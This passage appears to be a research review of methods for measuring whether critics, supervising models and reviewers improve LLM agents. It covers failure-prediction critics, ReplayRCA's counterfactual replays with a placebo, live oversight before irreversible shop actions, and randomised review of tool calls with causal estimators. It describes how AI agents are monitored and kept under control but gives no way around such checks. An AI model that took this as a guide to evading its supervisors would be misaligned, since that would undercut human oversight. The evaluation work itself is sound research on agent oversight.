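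### Larger critics and perfect prediction

Using a larger critic did not improve failure prediction. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 14 billion parameters in four configurations, and its AUROC ranged from 0.752 to 0.927, below the 0.936 of their critic with 0.6 billion parameters. They conclude that the variety of their training data was the limit. But they never let the larger critics interrupt an agent, and they did not test a frontier model as a critic, so a much stronger critic might still do better.

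They also estimated what perfect prediction would achieve by counting only interventions on runs that had failed without the critic. On HotPotQA, this would have raised Qwen from 57.0% to 64.7%, GLM from 70.3% to 75.0% and MiniMax from 64.0% to 68.0%. Perfect prediction sets d to zero in the formula, so the maximum gain is p·r. That maximum is low because r is low, and r depends on what the agent receives when the critic interrupts. A more useful intervention would raise it even if prediction didn't improve.

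They instead favour letting the agent finish two runs and keeping the better one. With a perfect judge, this would give success rates of 68.0% for Qwen, 77.0% for GLM and 75.0% for MiniMax, so they recommend choosing among finished runs whenever d exceeds r. But this requires a second full run of every task, and someone has to pick the right one. The researchers tested their critic as the judge on tasks where one run had succeeded and the other had failed. It picked correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but there is no evidence in them that the critic could achieve that gain.

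### How much a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues advise running 50 to 100 tasks with and without a critic to estimate p, r and d, and deploying the critic only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. But d can only be estimated from tasks that the agent solves alone. In the ALFWorld pilot, the agent solved 10.7% of tasks alone, so each pass through the 50 tasks includes only about five such tasks. If the critic disrupted three of five, the 95% confidence interval for d would run from about 0.15 to 0.95.

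The paper doesn't state how many passes the pilot made, but a single pass of 50 runs can't produce a success rate of 10.7%, and all the figures are consistent with three passes. Three passes would give 150 runs without the critic, of which 16 succeeded and 134 failed. The critic then disrupted 9 of the 16 successes (0.56) and recovered 16 of the 134 failures (0.12), a net gain of seven runs or 4.7 points, which is the improvement the researchers report for rollback. With only 16 successes to estimate d from, its interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.80, and even that is probably too narrow because the three passes repeat the same tasks.

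The imprecision in d matters less here because the formula multiplies d by only 0.11. But the net gain is also uncertain. If the critic made no difference, and each of the 25 changed outcomes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split of 16 to 9 or better would occur about 11% of the time.

In the full ALFWorld evaluation, success rose as the formula predicted, but by less. Qwen on its own succeeded on only 5.8% of tasks, and with the pilot's r and d the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points. The actual gains in the four settings were between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

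A pilot of this size is better suited to catching large harm, such as a loss like MiniMax's, which would appear as about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks. Estimating d well enough to apply it elsewhere takes far more runs. Getting within 10 points either way requires about 100 tasks that the agent solves alone, which means roughly 900 runs if it solves 10.7% of tasks. Vasudev and colleagues warn that r and d measured on one kind of task probably won't carry over to another.

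### Apparent recoveries and disruptions in ordinary reruns

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and attempts each task twice without a critic. About 25 tasks will fail first and then succeed, and about 25 will succeed first and then fail. The four-way table would count these as 25 recoveries and 25 disruptions, so r and d would both be about 0.5 even though no critic intervened.

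Two plain runs of the same agent produce, on average, as many apparent recoveries as disruptions. These cancel out in Δ, so a large enough experiment still gives the right policy gain. But they inflate both r and d, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse those rates. If all nine disruptions in the ALFWorld pilot were noise, about nine of the 16 recoveries probably were too. Noise alone would then give d = 0.56 and r = 0.067. With these values, the formula predicts that an intervention that does nothing would cause a 33-point loss for an agent that fails on 36% of tasks. The hypothetical 31-point loss above could be almost entirely due to this noise.

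Reruns of recorded tasks show the same pattern. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), runs recorded as successes tended to score lower when repeated, and runs recorded as failures tended to score higher, with almost no change on average. How much results vary between runs depends on the agent and the tasks. In data from two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, was much steadier on the 50 computer tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026). It got full credit in all five runs on 40 tasks and never got full credit on five others.

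Noise may explain much of what happened to Qwen on HotPotQA. If the best-of-two figure comes from two unassisted runs, the second run solves about 11 of the 43 questions per hundred that the first gets wrong, or 26%. Vasudev and colleagues report a lower recovery rate, 17%, for Qwen with the critic. In that case, rerunning Qwen without the critic would also produce about 11 apparent disruptions and 11 apparent recoveries per hundred questions. The one pass for which they list the counts had 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries. MiniMax's loss on the same benchmark is much too large to be noise, since it scored at least 61% in every pass alone and at most 42% in every pass with the critic.

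The pilot could measure the noise by running the agent without the critic a second time and comparing those two runs. Canale and Soulis measure the noise for a single step by replaying the original action.

### Later tests with more useful interventions

Vasudev and colleagues chose rollback and append because they are about the simplest interventions possible. They tried one richer intervention, in which the agent's own model wrote a short explanation to replace the standard warning. With this change, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without intervention, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

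Later studies have changed the critic, the agents and the intervention together, so they test the idea without replicating the experiment. Several suggest that the message's content matters a great deal. *RIPPLE* (2026), a study of coding agents, inserted different critiques at the same point in the same run. Compared with no critique, one that diagnosed the actual problem raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points. A generic critique of similar length and style, which is closer to Writer's warning, raised it by 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2.

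Whether an intervention helps also depends on the kind of failure. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen agent its error messages and a chance to retry. On a version of HotPotQA that requires searching, this rescued 24.2% of the failures that had left a visible error and 1.5% of the others. A confident wrong answer to a trivia question leaves no error message, so it may be especially hard for a critic to help on HotPotQA.

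Some interventions do help agents that already succeed most of the time, even though Vasudev and colleagues found consistent harm to such agents. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer. When the monitor raises an alarm, a frontier model steps in. The frontier model stepped in during 38 runs and recovered 23 of 70 failures, and the average task score rose from 82.9 to 86.8. The frontier model's greater ability could account for much of the gain.

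The closest follow-up is *Calibration Is Not Control*, by Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026). They compared two rules for deciding when a small agent should continue, give up or hand its task to GPT-5.4, a stronger model. One rule used the predicted probability of failure, and the other was trained on the results of trying each option. On 300 new ALFWorld tasks run live, the failure-based rule handed over 48% of the tasks, with an overall success rate of 37%. The rule trained on results handed over 35% and had a success rate of 45%, which also beat handing over every task (40%).

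Zhang and colleagues ran separate tests with a perfect expert in place of GPT-5.4. In states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time. Giving up was best 48% of the time, because many of those runs could no longer succeed even with the expert's help. No threshold on failure risk could separate the two groups. On HotPotQA, where the only available help was having the same model check its own answer, training on results brought no clear improvement.

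## Restoring a run and changing one action

Vasudev and colleagues compared separate runs of each task, so their counts included chance differences between runs. ReplayRCA, an October 2026 benchmark by Canale and Soulis, starts both sides of the comparison from the same moment in a single run.

They use the method to score models on diagnosing a failed run afterwards and on supervising a run without knowing how it will end.

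### The simulated shop

The shop's software, OpsWorld, stores customers, orders, refunds, documents, stock and outgoing e-mails in one data structure. The same tool call in the same state always gives the same result. The agent can look things up freely, but five of its tools take actions that OpsWorld treats as irreversible: issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an e-mail, adjusting stock and declaring the task complete.

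The tasks involve late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock, and each contains traps. For example, a memo with an innocuous title may move the promised delivery dates for the period of a strike, and so change which orders were late. At the hardest level, some facts, such as a handwritten delivery date, appear only in images. A program compares the shop's final state with the correct one, down to the cent for refunds, so no person or model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

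To restore the state before step t, the software starts the shop afresh and replays recorded actions 1 to t − 1. It checks that every tool result matches the recording byte for byte. If they all match, it executes the new action and shows the agent the result. The agent keeps its recorded history up to that point and makes all later decisions anew.

### The replacement and the placebo

An intervention consists of a step t and a replacement action a′. Let Y be 1 if the agent then completes the task correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Because the agent's behavior is partly random, Canale and Soulis let it continue k = 5 times after the replacement and another five times after its own action, aₜ. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

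ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

They call this difference causal repair and give it in percentage points. The second term is the placebo.

The placebo accounts for outcomes that change when an agent simply tries again. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failed web tasks, each done by a team of agents, without guidance. Within three attempts, 6.9% succeeded. Of 162 reruns of tasks that had succeeded at first, 85 failed.

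One late-delivery task shows how the score works. The agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took 44 steps and failed because the required e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models that diagnosed the run replaced the e-mail at step 43 with one that led to success in all five continuations. With its own e-mail, the agent succeeded in one of five. Each of the seven models therefore scored 5/5 − 1/5, or +80 points.

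Gemini 3.8 Flash chose to correct the refund at step 42, raising it from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent never succeeded after this correction but succeeded three times out of five with its original refund, so the correction scored −60. Without the placebo, it would have scored 0 and looked useless rather than harmful.

Claude Fable 5.1 went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order. The agent then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none after its original action, so the repair scored +60. A failed run can have several points where changing one action would make it succeed, and causal repair gives credit for any of them, wherever the mistake began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund are both valid repairs.

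Scores for single runs are imprecise. If the new e-mail made no difference and six of the ten continuations would have succeeded anyway, five of those successes would fall on the replacement side by chance about 2% of the time. For the −60 result, the corresponding figure is about 8%. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses similar forks to train coding agents, warns that one pair of continuations does not establish the effect of a single action.

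Averages over many runs are much steadier. When Canale and Soulis rescored the 13 models with one continuation instead of five, their overall scores changed by only 3.2 points on average. They estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes about 84 failed runs, and they had 62. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore do better to add more runs than more continuations per run.

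### Two tracks

In the first track, autopsy, a model receives the whole failed run and is told that it failed but not why. It may choose any step. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple tests. Five of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model.

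In the second track, live oversight, a supervisor sees the run's history and the pending action before each irreversible action. It either lets the agent proceed or replaces the action with its own. It may intervene once per run and doesn't know whether the run will fail. The researchers include successful runs so that false alarms also count.

The supervising model cannot explain itself to the agent in either track, because the software removes or shortens free text in the replacement action. A clerk who rejects a refund and gives the reason could do more than these supervisors.

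### Why the recording stays valid until the first intervention

The "live" supervisors work through recorded runs. This is valid because an approval changes nothing in the shop or in the agent's history. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, relies on the same property. When the evaluator reuses the logged steps, everything before the change is guaranteed to be identical.

One recording can therefore serve every supervisor, even though they step in at different points. As with the clinical audits, this assumes that knowing about the review wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

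After the first replacement, the rest of the recording no longer applies, so the software restores the state and runs the agent live from there. If the policy allows only one intervention, the average of ρ over all runs, counting 0 where the supervisor never steps in, estimates the policy gain R(π) − R(π₀) for that collection of runs.

Allowing several interventions would take more live execution. The first replacement leads to five continuations, each with new irreversible actions that the supervisor has never seen. To measure the total effect, the evaluator would have to keep the supervisor active in all five. To measure each later correction separately, the evaluator would also have to restore the state before that correction, then run five continuations with it and five with the placebo. A second intervention in each of the five continuations would add 50 continuations to the original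 10. The randomised design of Sawarni and colleagues avoids this branching because the agent and reviewer run live throughout.

Replaying a run with a single intervention takes few agent steps. Across Canale and Soulis's study, continuations averaged about six steps, compared with 66 for the failed runs.

### Five supervisors on 87 runs

Each of the five supervisors saw the same 62 failing and 25 succeeding runs. The two effects in the table are average causal repair, measured in points. The net score subtracts 5 points for each intervention.

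| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Effect on failing runs | False alarms in 25 succeeding runs | Effect on succeeding runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 | 2 | +0.8 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 | 3 | +0.8 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 | 0.0 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 | 8 | +0.8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 | 3 | 0.0 | +18.1 |

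Gemini's net score follows from the other columns. It intervened 61 times, 59 times in failing runs and twice in succeeding ones, so

(62 × 45.5 + 25 × 0.8 − 61 × 5) / 87 = (2,821 + 20 − 305) / 87 = +29.1.

Gemini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, are too close to tell apart. Three of the ten pairwise differences between supervisors were significant after correction.

False alarms did almost no damage, unlike the disruptions caused by Writer's critic. In most of them, the supervisor issued a refund or e-mail in place of the agent's own, and the agent still completed the task. However, the false-alarm rates are uncertain because there were only 25 successful runs. Gemini's two false alarms in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 26%.

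Canale and Soulis chose the 5-point charge for an intervention rather than measuring it. It equals a twentieth of the value of a successful run. They also tried charges of 0, 10 and 20 points, and the ranking of the five supervisors stayed the same.

The charge applies to interventions but not to examining actions. Gemini examined 872 pending actions, about ten per run, and intervened in 61. Examining an action takes a model some computing time, but a person would have to read the run so far and decide whether to intervene. A charge of 3.3 points per action examined would cancel Gemini's whole benefit, even with no charge for intervening.

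### GPT-6.1 Sol as diagnoser and supervisor

Four of the supervisors also took part in the autopsy track, so their scores on the same 62 failing runs can show whether people who diagnose failures well also supervise well. The live scores here exclude the intervention charge.

| Model | Autopsy | Live | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 | 0.002 |
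| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to +6 | 0.452 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to +7 | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | −8 to +14 | 0.609 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's drop remains significant after correction for the four tests (p = 0.010). The other three differences are not significant, but their intervals are wide enough to include a gap of several points. The results are also not enough to conclude that Sol differs from all the others. Its drop is about 10 points larger than GPT-6 Luna's, but a rough calculation that treats the two intervals as independent gives a range of −3 to +24 points for that difference.

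Sol stepped in early, on average less than a third of the way through the run. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. An agent could still make the same mistake after reading the right document, and by then Sol had used its only intervention. In 40% of the runs, Sol stepped in before the step it named in its own autopsy.

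The narrower choice of steps in the live track probably doesn't explain the drop. A live supervisor can act only before irreversible actions, but 90% of Sol's valid autopsy answers already named such a step, and those answers averaged +48.2.

The limit of one intervention may explain part of this result, though. With two interventions, a supervisor could make the agent read the policy and still correct the refund later if necessary. The autopsy reviewer also knows that the run failed and how it ended, while the live supervisor doesn't. The experiment changes these conditions together, so it shows that autopsy scores can be a poor guide to choosing a supervisor, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

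### How the choice of runs affects the scores

Canale and Soulis selected stable runs. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They then replayed the agent's own first irreversible action five times and dropped the run if more than one continuation succeeded. Of 124 ordinary failures, 62 passed both tests. They kept a successful run only if at least four of five continuations also succeeded.

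This selection probably makes the supervisors look better. A stable failure leaves the most room for improvement, whereas if the agent would have recovered half the time anyway, a correction could add at most 50 points. A stable success is also likely to be harder to break than a lucky one. An agent in ordinary use produces many runs between these extremes, and the experiment has no results for them.

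The placebo is still necessary for runs chosen this way, because the stability test covers only one step. The selected failed runs succeeded in an average of 3.5% of continuations from the first irreversible action, compared with 27.7% from randomly chosen steps. The difference may be because many of the random steps came early enough for the agent to read something it had missed.

The net score also depends on how often the agent fails, which it did in 71% of the 87 runs. If the agent failed only 10% of the time and Gemini kept its current rates on each kind of run, the net score would be about +4.4.

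All the failures came from small models. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, in 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks. Only three failures were systematic, and in the stability test the agent recovered from them in 60% to 80% of continuations. The study therefore doesn't show whether a supervisor could correct the rarer mistakes of a strong agent.

Another concern with the control runs is that Qwen produced 18 of the 25 successes and none of the failures, so a supervisor that recognised Qwen's style could have approved its runs without checking them. If supervisors had done this, their false alarms would have been concentrated on the other agents' successes. Canale and Soulis added six more successes from the other agents for four of the supervisors, and false alarms were still more common in reviews of Qwen's successes (16 of 90, or 18%) than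 in reviews of the others' (5 of 59, or 8%). Removing Qwen's runs also left the ranking of the supervisors unchanged. These results make the shortcut unlikely, although a full test would need equal numbers of failures and successes from each agent.

The supervisors were all models, and their results don't carry over to people. A failed run averaged about 14,000 tokens as the diagnosers saw it, and a live supervisor had to reconsider the growing record at every checkpoint. The experiment provides no evidence of how accurately or quickly a person would do this.

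### When the environment is random

OpsWorld is easy to restore because nothing in it is random and nothing outside it can change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested restoration in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed script, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

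The researchers saved the state at 24 points and restored copies whose contents matched exactly. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run still diverged from the original for 9 of the 24 points. When they failed 20% of the time, it diverged for 20. The saved state lacked only the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed, so a call that had succeeded in the original run could fail in the restored one. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched. Re-executing the earlier steps from the same random seed also worked.

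Comparing the five restored copies with each other would have missed the problem, because they all started from the same wrong position and always agreed. Checking the final result would also have missed it, because the script repeated failed calls until they worked, so the result was always the same. A real agent might react differently to an extra failure, but the experiment did not measure this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited restored run with a separately executed original and reporting how often they agree.

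A placebo protects against part of this problem. If the replacement and the placebo start from the same faulty copy, comparing them still gives a fair estimate of the replacement's effect in that copy, but the copy may not match the run the evaluator wanted to study.

The agent's model adds randomness of its own. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choice, because their calculations depend on how the server groups requests. In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a hosted model reproduced none of four outputs when it received identical requests with the same seed, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 outputs. An evaluator therefore can't expect a hosted agent to repeat a run exactly, and usually has to compare success rates over repeated continuations.

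Restarting from an early step also makes the agent redo every later decision. Shah points out that this can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter. The placebo in ReplayRCA removes this effect on average, since the agent redoes the later decisions in both the placebo runs and the runs with the changed action.

### When the outside world can change

Luan and colleagues studied agents working on web tasks. Their software restarts the agents and intercepts each call to a model or tool. Before the chosen step, it checks that each request matches the recorded one, then returns the recorded result. From that step on, it sends the calls to the actual model or tool.

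The steps before the chosen one matched the recording in every case, but the agents failed in the same way in only 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when the researchers reran the whole task. In one case, a request to Wikipedia that had succeeded in the original run returned a "too many requests" error when repeated. In 71% of the cases, the software reused only two or three recorded steps, so most of the run was new. The advantage over a full rerun grew from about 10 percentage points in those cases to 26 when the software could reuse nine or more steps.

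Replaying recorded results restores what the agent has seen but not the world it acts on. If a shop replays an old order record to its agent, the record may show an £80 order with no refunds even though a clerk has since refunded it. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where the evaluator has reset, isolated or restored the relevant outside state.

Executing the old actions again can also duplicate their effects. In a real payment system, a replayed refund could pay the customer twice. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes while training agents, avoids such duplicates by restoring saved copies of the files and of the programs that were running. It also keeps agents from changing anything outside their isolated environment.

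Saved copies can be incomplete. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, the database is easy to save, but the trajectory logs and files are not enough to reconstruct the model's exact input before its next step. The software in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves the memory of running programs, including the browser. However, it has to close open network connections, and its consistency tests can't prove that two copies will behave alike when outside services are involved.

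Conversations need particular care because the user's next message depends on what the agent says. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restores 129 points at which agents had just made a mistake, some of them in conversations with a simulated user. In each continuation, the simulated user always writes new replies instead of reusing recorded ones.

Their experiment starts after the harmful action, whereas ReplayRCA intervenes before it. Recovery was rare. The best of 12 models fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with guidance on how to repair the mistake. On one set of tasks without a live user, a notice that something had gone wrong made almost no difference. Guidance raised the number of corrected mistakes from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, but only 37 of those runs ended in full recovery.

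Dokme and colleagues also checked whether each mistake could be repaired. They demonstrated a repair for 57 of the mistakes, proved that 15 could not be repaired, and could not determine either way for the other 57. Where they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself, so a reviewer who intervened one step later would have been too late.

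## Estimating the effect of review by assigning it at random

In experiments from November 2026 by Sawarni and colleagues at Stanford University, the software decides at random, whenever the agent proposes a tool call, whether a reviewer checks the call before it runs. The researchers can therefore run each task forward, without restoring states or branching continuations.

The software fixes the proposal before the coin toss that decides whether a call is reviewed, and it records the history, the result of the toss and the final outcome. Because only chance separates reviewed calls from unreviewed ones, the two groups are alike on average in everything that came before the toss, including things nobody recorded. This isn't true of ordinary logs. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they show only the outcome of the action taken, which someone may have chosen for a reason.

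The design comes from health research. Klasnja and colleagues described the micro-randomised trial in 2015 as a way to develop programs that offer support at the right moment, such as an app that reminds people to take a walk. Researchers randomise each person's treatment many times during the trial instead of once at the start. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes such a trial in a psychotherapy class. After each practice session, the software chose one of four review activities at random, with or without feedback from an AI. Students started sessions when they liked, so some had more random assignments than others, just as some agent runs have more tool calls. That trial measured immediate effects, while Sawarni and colleagues measure how the whole run turns out.

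### The simulated shop, the simulated phone and the reviewer

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service desk with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The run succeeds if the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database and tells her both amounts.

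The benchmark's designers wrote each task to have only one correct final database, so a program can score it. The program can miss some violations, such as a return that the customer never confirmed. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the newer version, the customer has no tools and so cannot complete the task for the agent. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the retail part.

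The other benchmark, Apple's *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), simulates a phone. Its tools depend on one another, so an agent can't send a text message while the cellular connection is off. The score compares the agent's tool calls, its replies and the state of the phone with the task's requirements. It gives partial credit, but drops to zero if the run meets a failure condition.

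Sawarni and colleagues tested two small agents, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort. For Retail, they ran 114 original tasks and 114 variants ten times each, for a total of 2,280 runs per agent. For ToolSandbox, they ran 129 scenarios three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 3,096 runs per agent.

The reviewer was GPT-6 Luna with high reasoning effort. In Retail, it saw the shop's policy, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the proposed call, but couldn't look anything up in the database. Its instructions were to check the customer's identity, the details of the call, the evidence for it and any confirmation the policy required. It could approve the proposal, replace it, or suggest one question for the customer. A replacement was always a single call, even if the agent had proposed several at once.

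The ToolSandbox reviewer had similar powers and also received the rules of the phone's software. In variants that scramble the tools' names or documentation, the reviewer got the relevant rules while the agent saw only the scrambled version, so part of any benefit may come from better documentation rather than from checking the agent's work.

### Three ways to define the effect

The value of reviewing an order cancellation depends on what happens later in the run. If the reviewer will also check the next five calls, a mistake missed now may still come to light. Sawarni and colleagues therefore define the effect of one review relative to a policy π for the later ones. Let Y_t(1; π) be the final outcome if decision t gets a review and later reviews follow π, and Y_t(0; π) the outcome if decision t gets none. The effect at history h is

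b(h; π) = E[Y_t(1; π) − Y_t(0; π) | H_t = h].

Statisticians call this a blip. To average it over a group G, such as all proposed cancellations, the researchers use

τ(G; π) = E_g[Σ b(H_t; π)] / E_g[N_G].

The sum is over the decisions in G, N_G is the number of such decisions in a run, and g is the coin-tossing policy that produced the data.

If π is g, later reviews stay random, and τ(G; g) measures what a review adds when about half of the later calls are also reviewed. If π is π₀, the policy of never reviewing, τ(G; 0) measures what a review adds when it is the last one in the run.

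The remaining quantity is the policy gain,

Δ(G) = R(π_G) − R(π₀),

where π_G reviews every call in G and nothing else. The paper writes V instead of R, because the outcome can also be a score. A shop that has to choose a review rule needs the policy gain, while the single effects can suggest which calls the rule should cover.

### Why the single effects don't add up to the gain

Suppose each run has two tool calls. The agent succeeds 60% of the time without review and 80% of the time when a reviewer checks one or both calls. The second review adds nothing because both reviews would catch the same wrong order number.

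With no later review, reviewing the first call raises the success rate from 0.6 to 0.8, an effect of 0.2. Reviewing the second call has an effect of 0.2 in the half of runs where the first call was not reviewed and 0 in the other half, so its average effect is 0.1. The two effects add up to 0.3, but reviewing both calls raises the success rate by only 0.2.

The sum is too large because half of the runs used to estimate the 0.1 had no first review, and a policy of reviewing everything never produces such runs. Adding up the effects along the histories that the policy does produce gives the right answer. The first review adds 0.2 and the second adds 0 in a run that has already had one, so the total is 0.2.

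With random later reviews, each of the two effects is 0.1, so they add up to the gain of 0.2. This happens only because there are exactly two calls and a fair coin decides whether each is reviewed. If there were three calls and one review were still enough, each effect would be 0.05 and the sum would be 0.15.

### Weighting by the probability of review

Inverse probability weighting divides each outcome by the probability of the assignment that preceded it. If large refunds go to review 90% of the time, the few unreviewed ones each get a weight of 10, so they represent all large refunds. If a fair coin decides each review, every weight is 2, and the method essentially compares the success rates after reviewed and unreviewed calls. This estimates τ(G; g), because the later reviews in the data were random.

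A whole policy is much harder to evaluate this way, because the weight applies to the entire sequence of tosses. In a run with ten decisions, the tosses match "always review" with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If all 2,280 Retail runs had ten decisions, about two would match, and each would have a weight of 1,024. Matches with "review only cancellations" would be just as rare, because every other call would have to go unreviewed by chance.

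For single effects, the researchers use augmented inverse probability weighting, which makes the estimate more precise by adding predictions. A statistical model predicts the chance of success from the history, once with review, m(h,1), and once without, m(h,0). Each decision then gets the score

D = m(h,1) − m(h,0) + (A/e)[Y − m(h,1)] − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))[Y − m(h,0)],

where A is 1 for a reviewed call and 0 otherwise, e is the probability of review and Y is the actual outcome. The average of D over a group is the estimated effect. The model never predicts a run that it learned from, because the researchers train it on four-fifths of the runs and apply it to the rest, rotating through all five parts.

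Wrong predictions don't bias the result, but better ones make the interval narrower. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 with review and 0.6 without, but the true rates are 0.75 and 0.6. Reviewed calls then score 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 on average, and unreviewed calls score 0.1. The average of the two is 0.15, which is the true difference.

The method requires known assignment probabilities, and both assignments must be possible at every history in question. It also assumes that a review in one run doesn't affect another run. This holds for a model that starts afresh each time, but not for a clerk with a backlog.

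### Correcting for the other reviews in a run

Instead of looking for runs that happen to match a policy, the researchers adjust every run for the reviews that the policy would have added or left out. This requires a formula for how the effect of a review depends on the history, called a structural nested mean model:

b(h; π) = f(h)ᵀβ_s(h).

Here f(h) is a list of features of the history, and β_s(h) is a list of weights for the current phase of the run. The Retail model has 24 features. Sixteen indicate which tools the agent proposes, and others record events such as whether an earlier call returned an error or an earlier review changed a proposal. The model has separate weights for four phases. The first begins at the start of the run, the second after the agent first identifies the customer, the third after it first looks up an order or product, and the fourth after it first changes the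 database. This gives up to 96 weights for each agent and each policy.

The researchers find the weights by g-estimation. For each decision, they use the weights to correct the run's outcome for the effects of later reviews that differ from the target policy. They choose the weights so that, once the effect of the current review is also removed, the remaining outcome is unrelated to the current toss. The right weights must have this property because the toss was random. For Retail, the calculation starts with the last phase and works backward.

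In the two-call example with "never review" as the target, g-estimation first finds the effect of the second review, which is 0.2 without a first review and 0 with one. Subtracting it leaves a success rate of 0.6 in all runs without a first review and 0.8 in all runs with one, so the effect of the first review is 0.2. The value of a policy is then

R(π) = E_g[Y + Σ (π(H_t) − A_t) b(H_t; π)].

This adds the effect of each review that the policy would have assigned but the coin flip did not, and subtracts the effect of each review that the coin flip assigned but the policy would not have.

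| Calls reviewed by chance | Success rate | Adjusted to "always review" | Adjusted to "never review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.6 |
| First only | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.6 |

All four kinds of run now contribute to both estimates, and the gain comes out at 0.2.

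The drawback is that the formula has to be right. If it had no feature for whether the first call got a review, it would give the second review an effect of 0.1 in every run. The estimated gain from reviewing only the first call would then also be 0.1, half its true value. Randomisation doesn't prevent this error, and collecting more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

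The real Retail model has a feature for earlier corrections, but within a phase it shifts the effect of review by the same amount for every kind of call. The model therefore couldn't represent a correction that made it pointless to review an address change but not a cancellation. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals for policy gains, and for effects with no later review, are valid only if the model is correct.

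### Which calls benefited from review

The paper shows the Retail effects only in charts, without numbers. When later reviews were assigned at random, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls raised its success rate, both for calls that read the database and for calls that change it. Among the reads, the estimates were positive for identifying the customer and looking up an order, but the interval for product look-ups included zero. Among the changes, the intervals were above zero for cancelling an order and changing its items, but the interval for changing the payment method included zero. A read can't damage an order by itself, so reviewing one can help only by affecting what the agent does next, and a check of single calls would miss that effect.

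For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing reads had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing customer account lookups had a positive effect. The effect of reviewing the other reads must therefore average around zero or slightly below. Review may have done some harm there, or the difference may be due to chance.

The printed ToolSandbox figures cover a few groups of calls. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls that involve time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and a time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A small model could plausibly make mistakes when building a timestamp, and a rule that targets this one tool would need few reviews.

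But the timestamp tool is one of 49 groups the researchers examined, and the intervals aren't adjusted for the number of groups. The result has a p-value of about 0.02. If review had no effect in any group, about one of the 49 would, on average, still have an estimate this far from zero relative to its uncertainty. The researchers treat such findings as candidates for a separate trial in which the comparison is fixed in advance.

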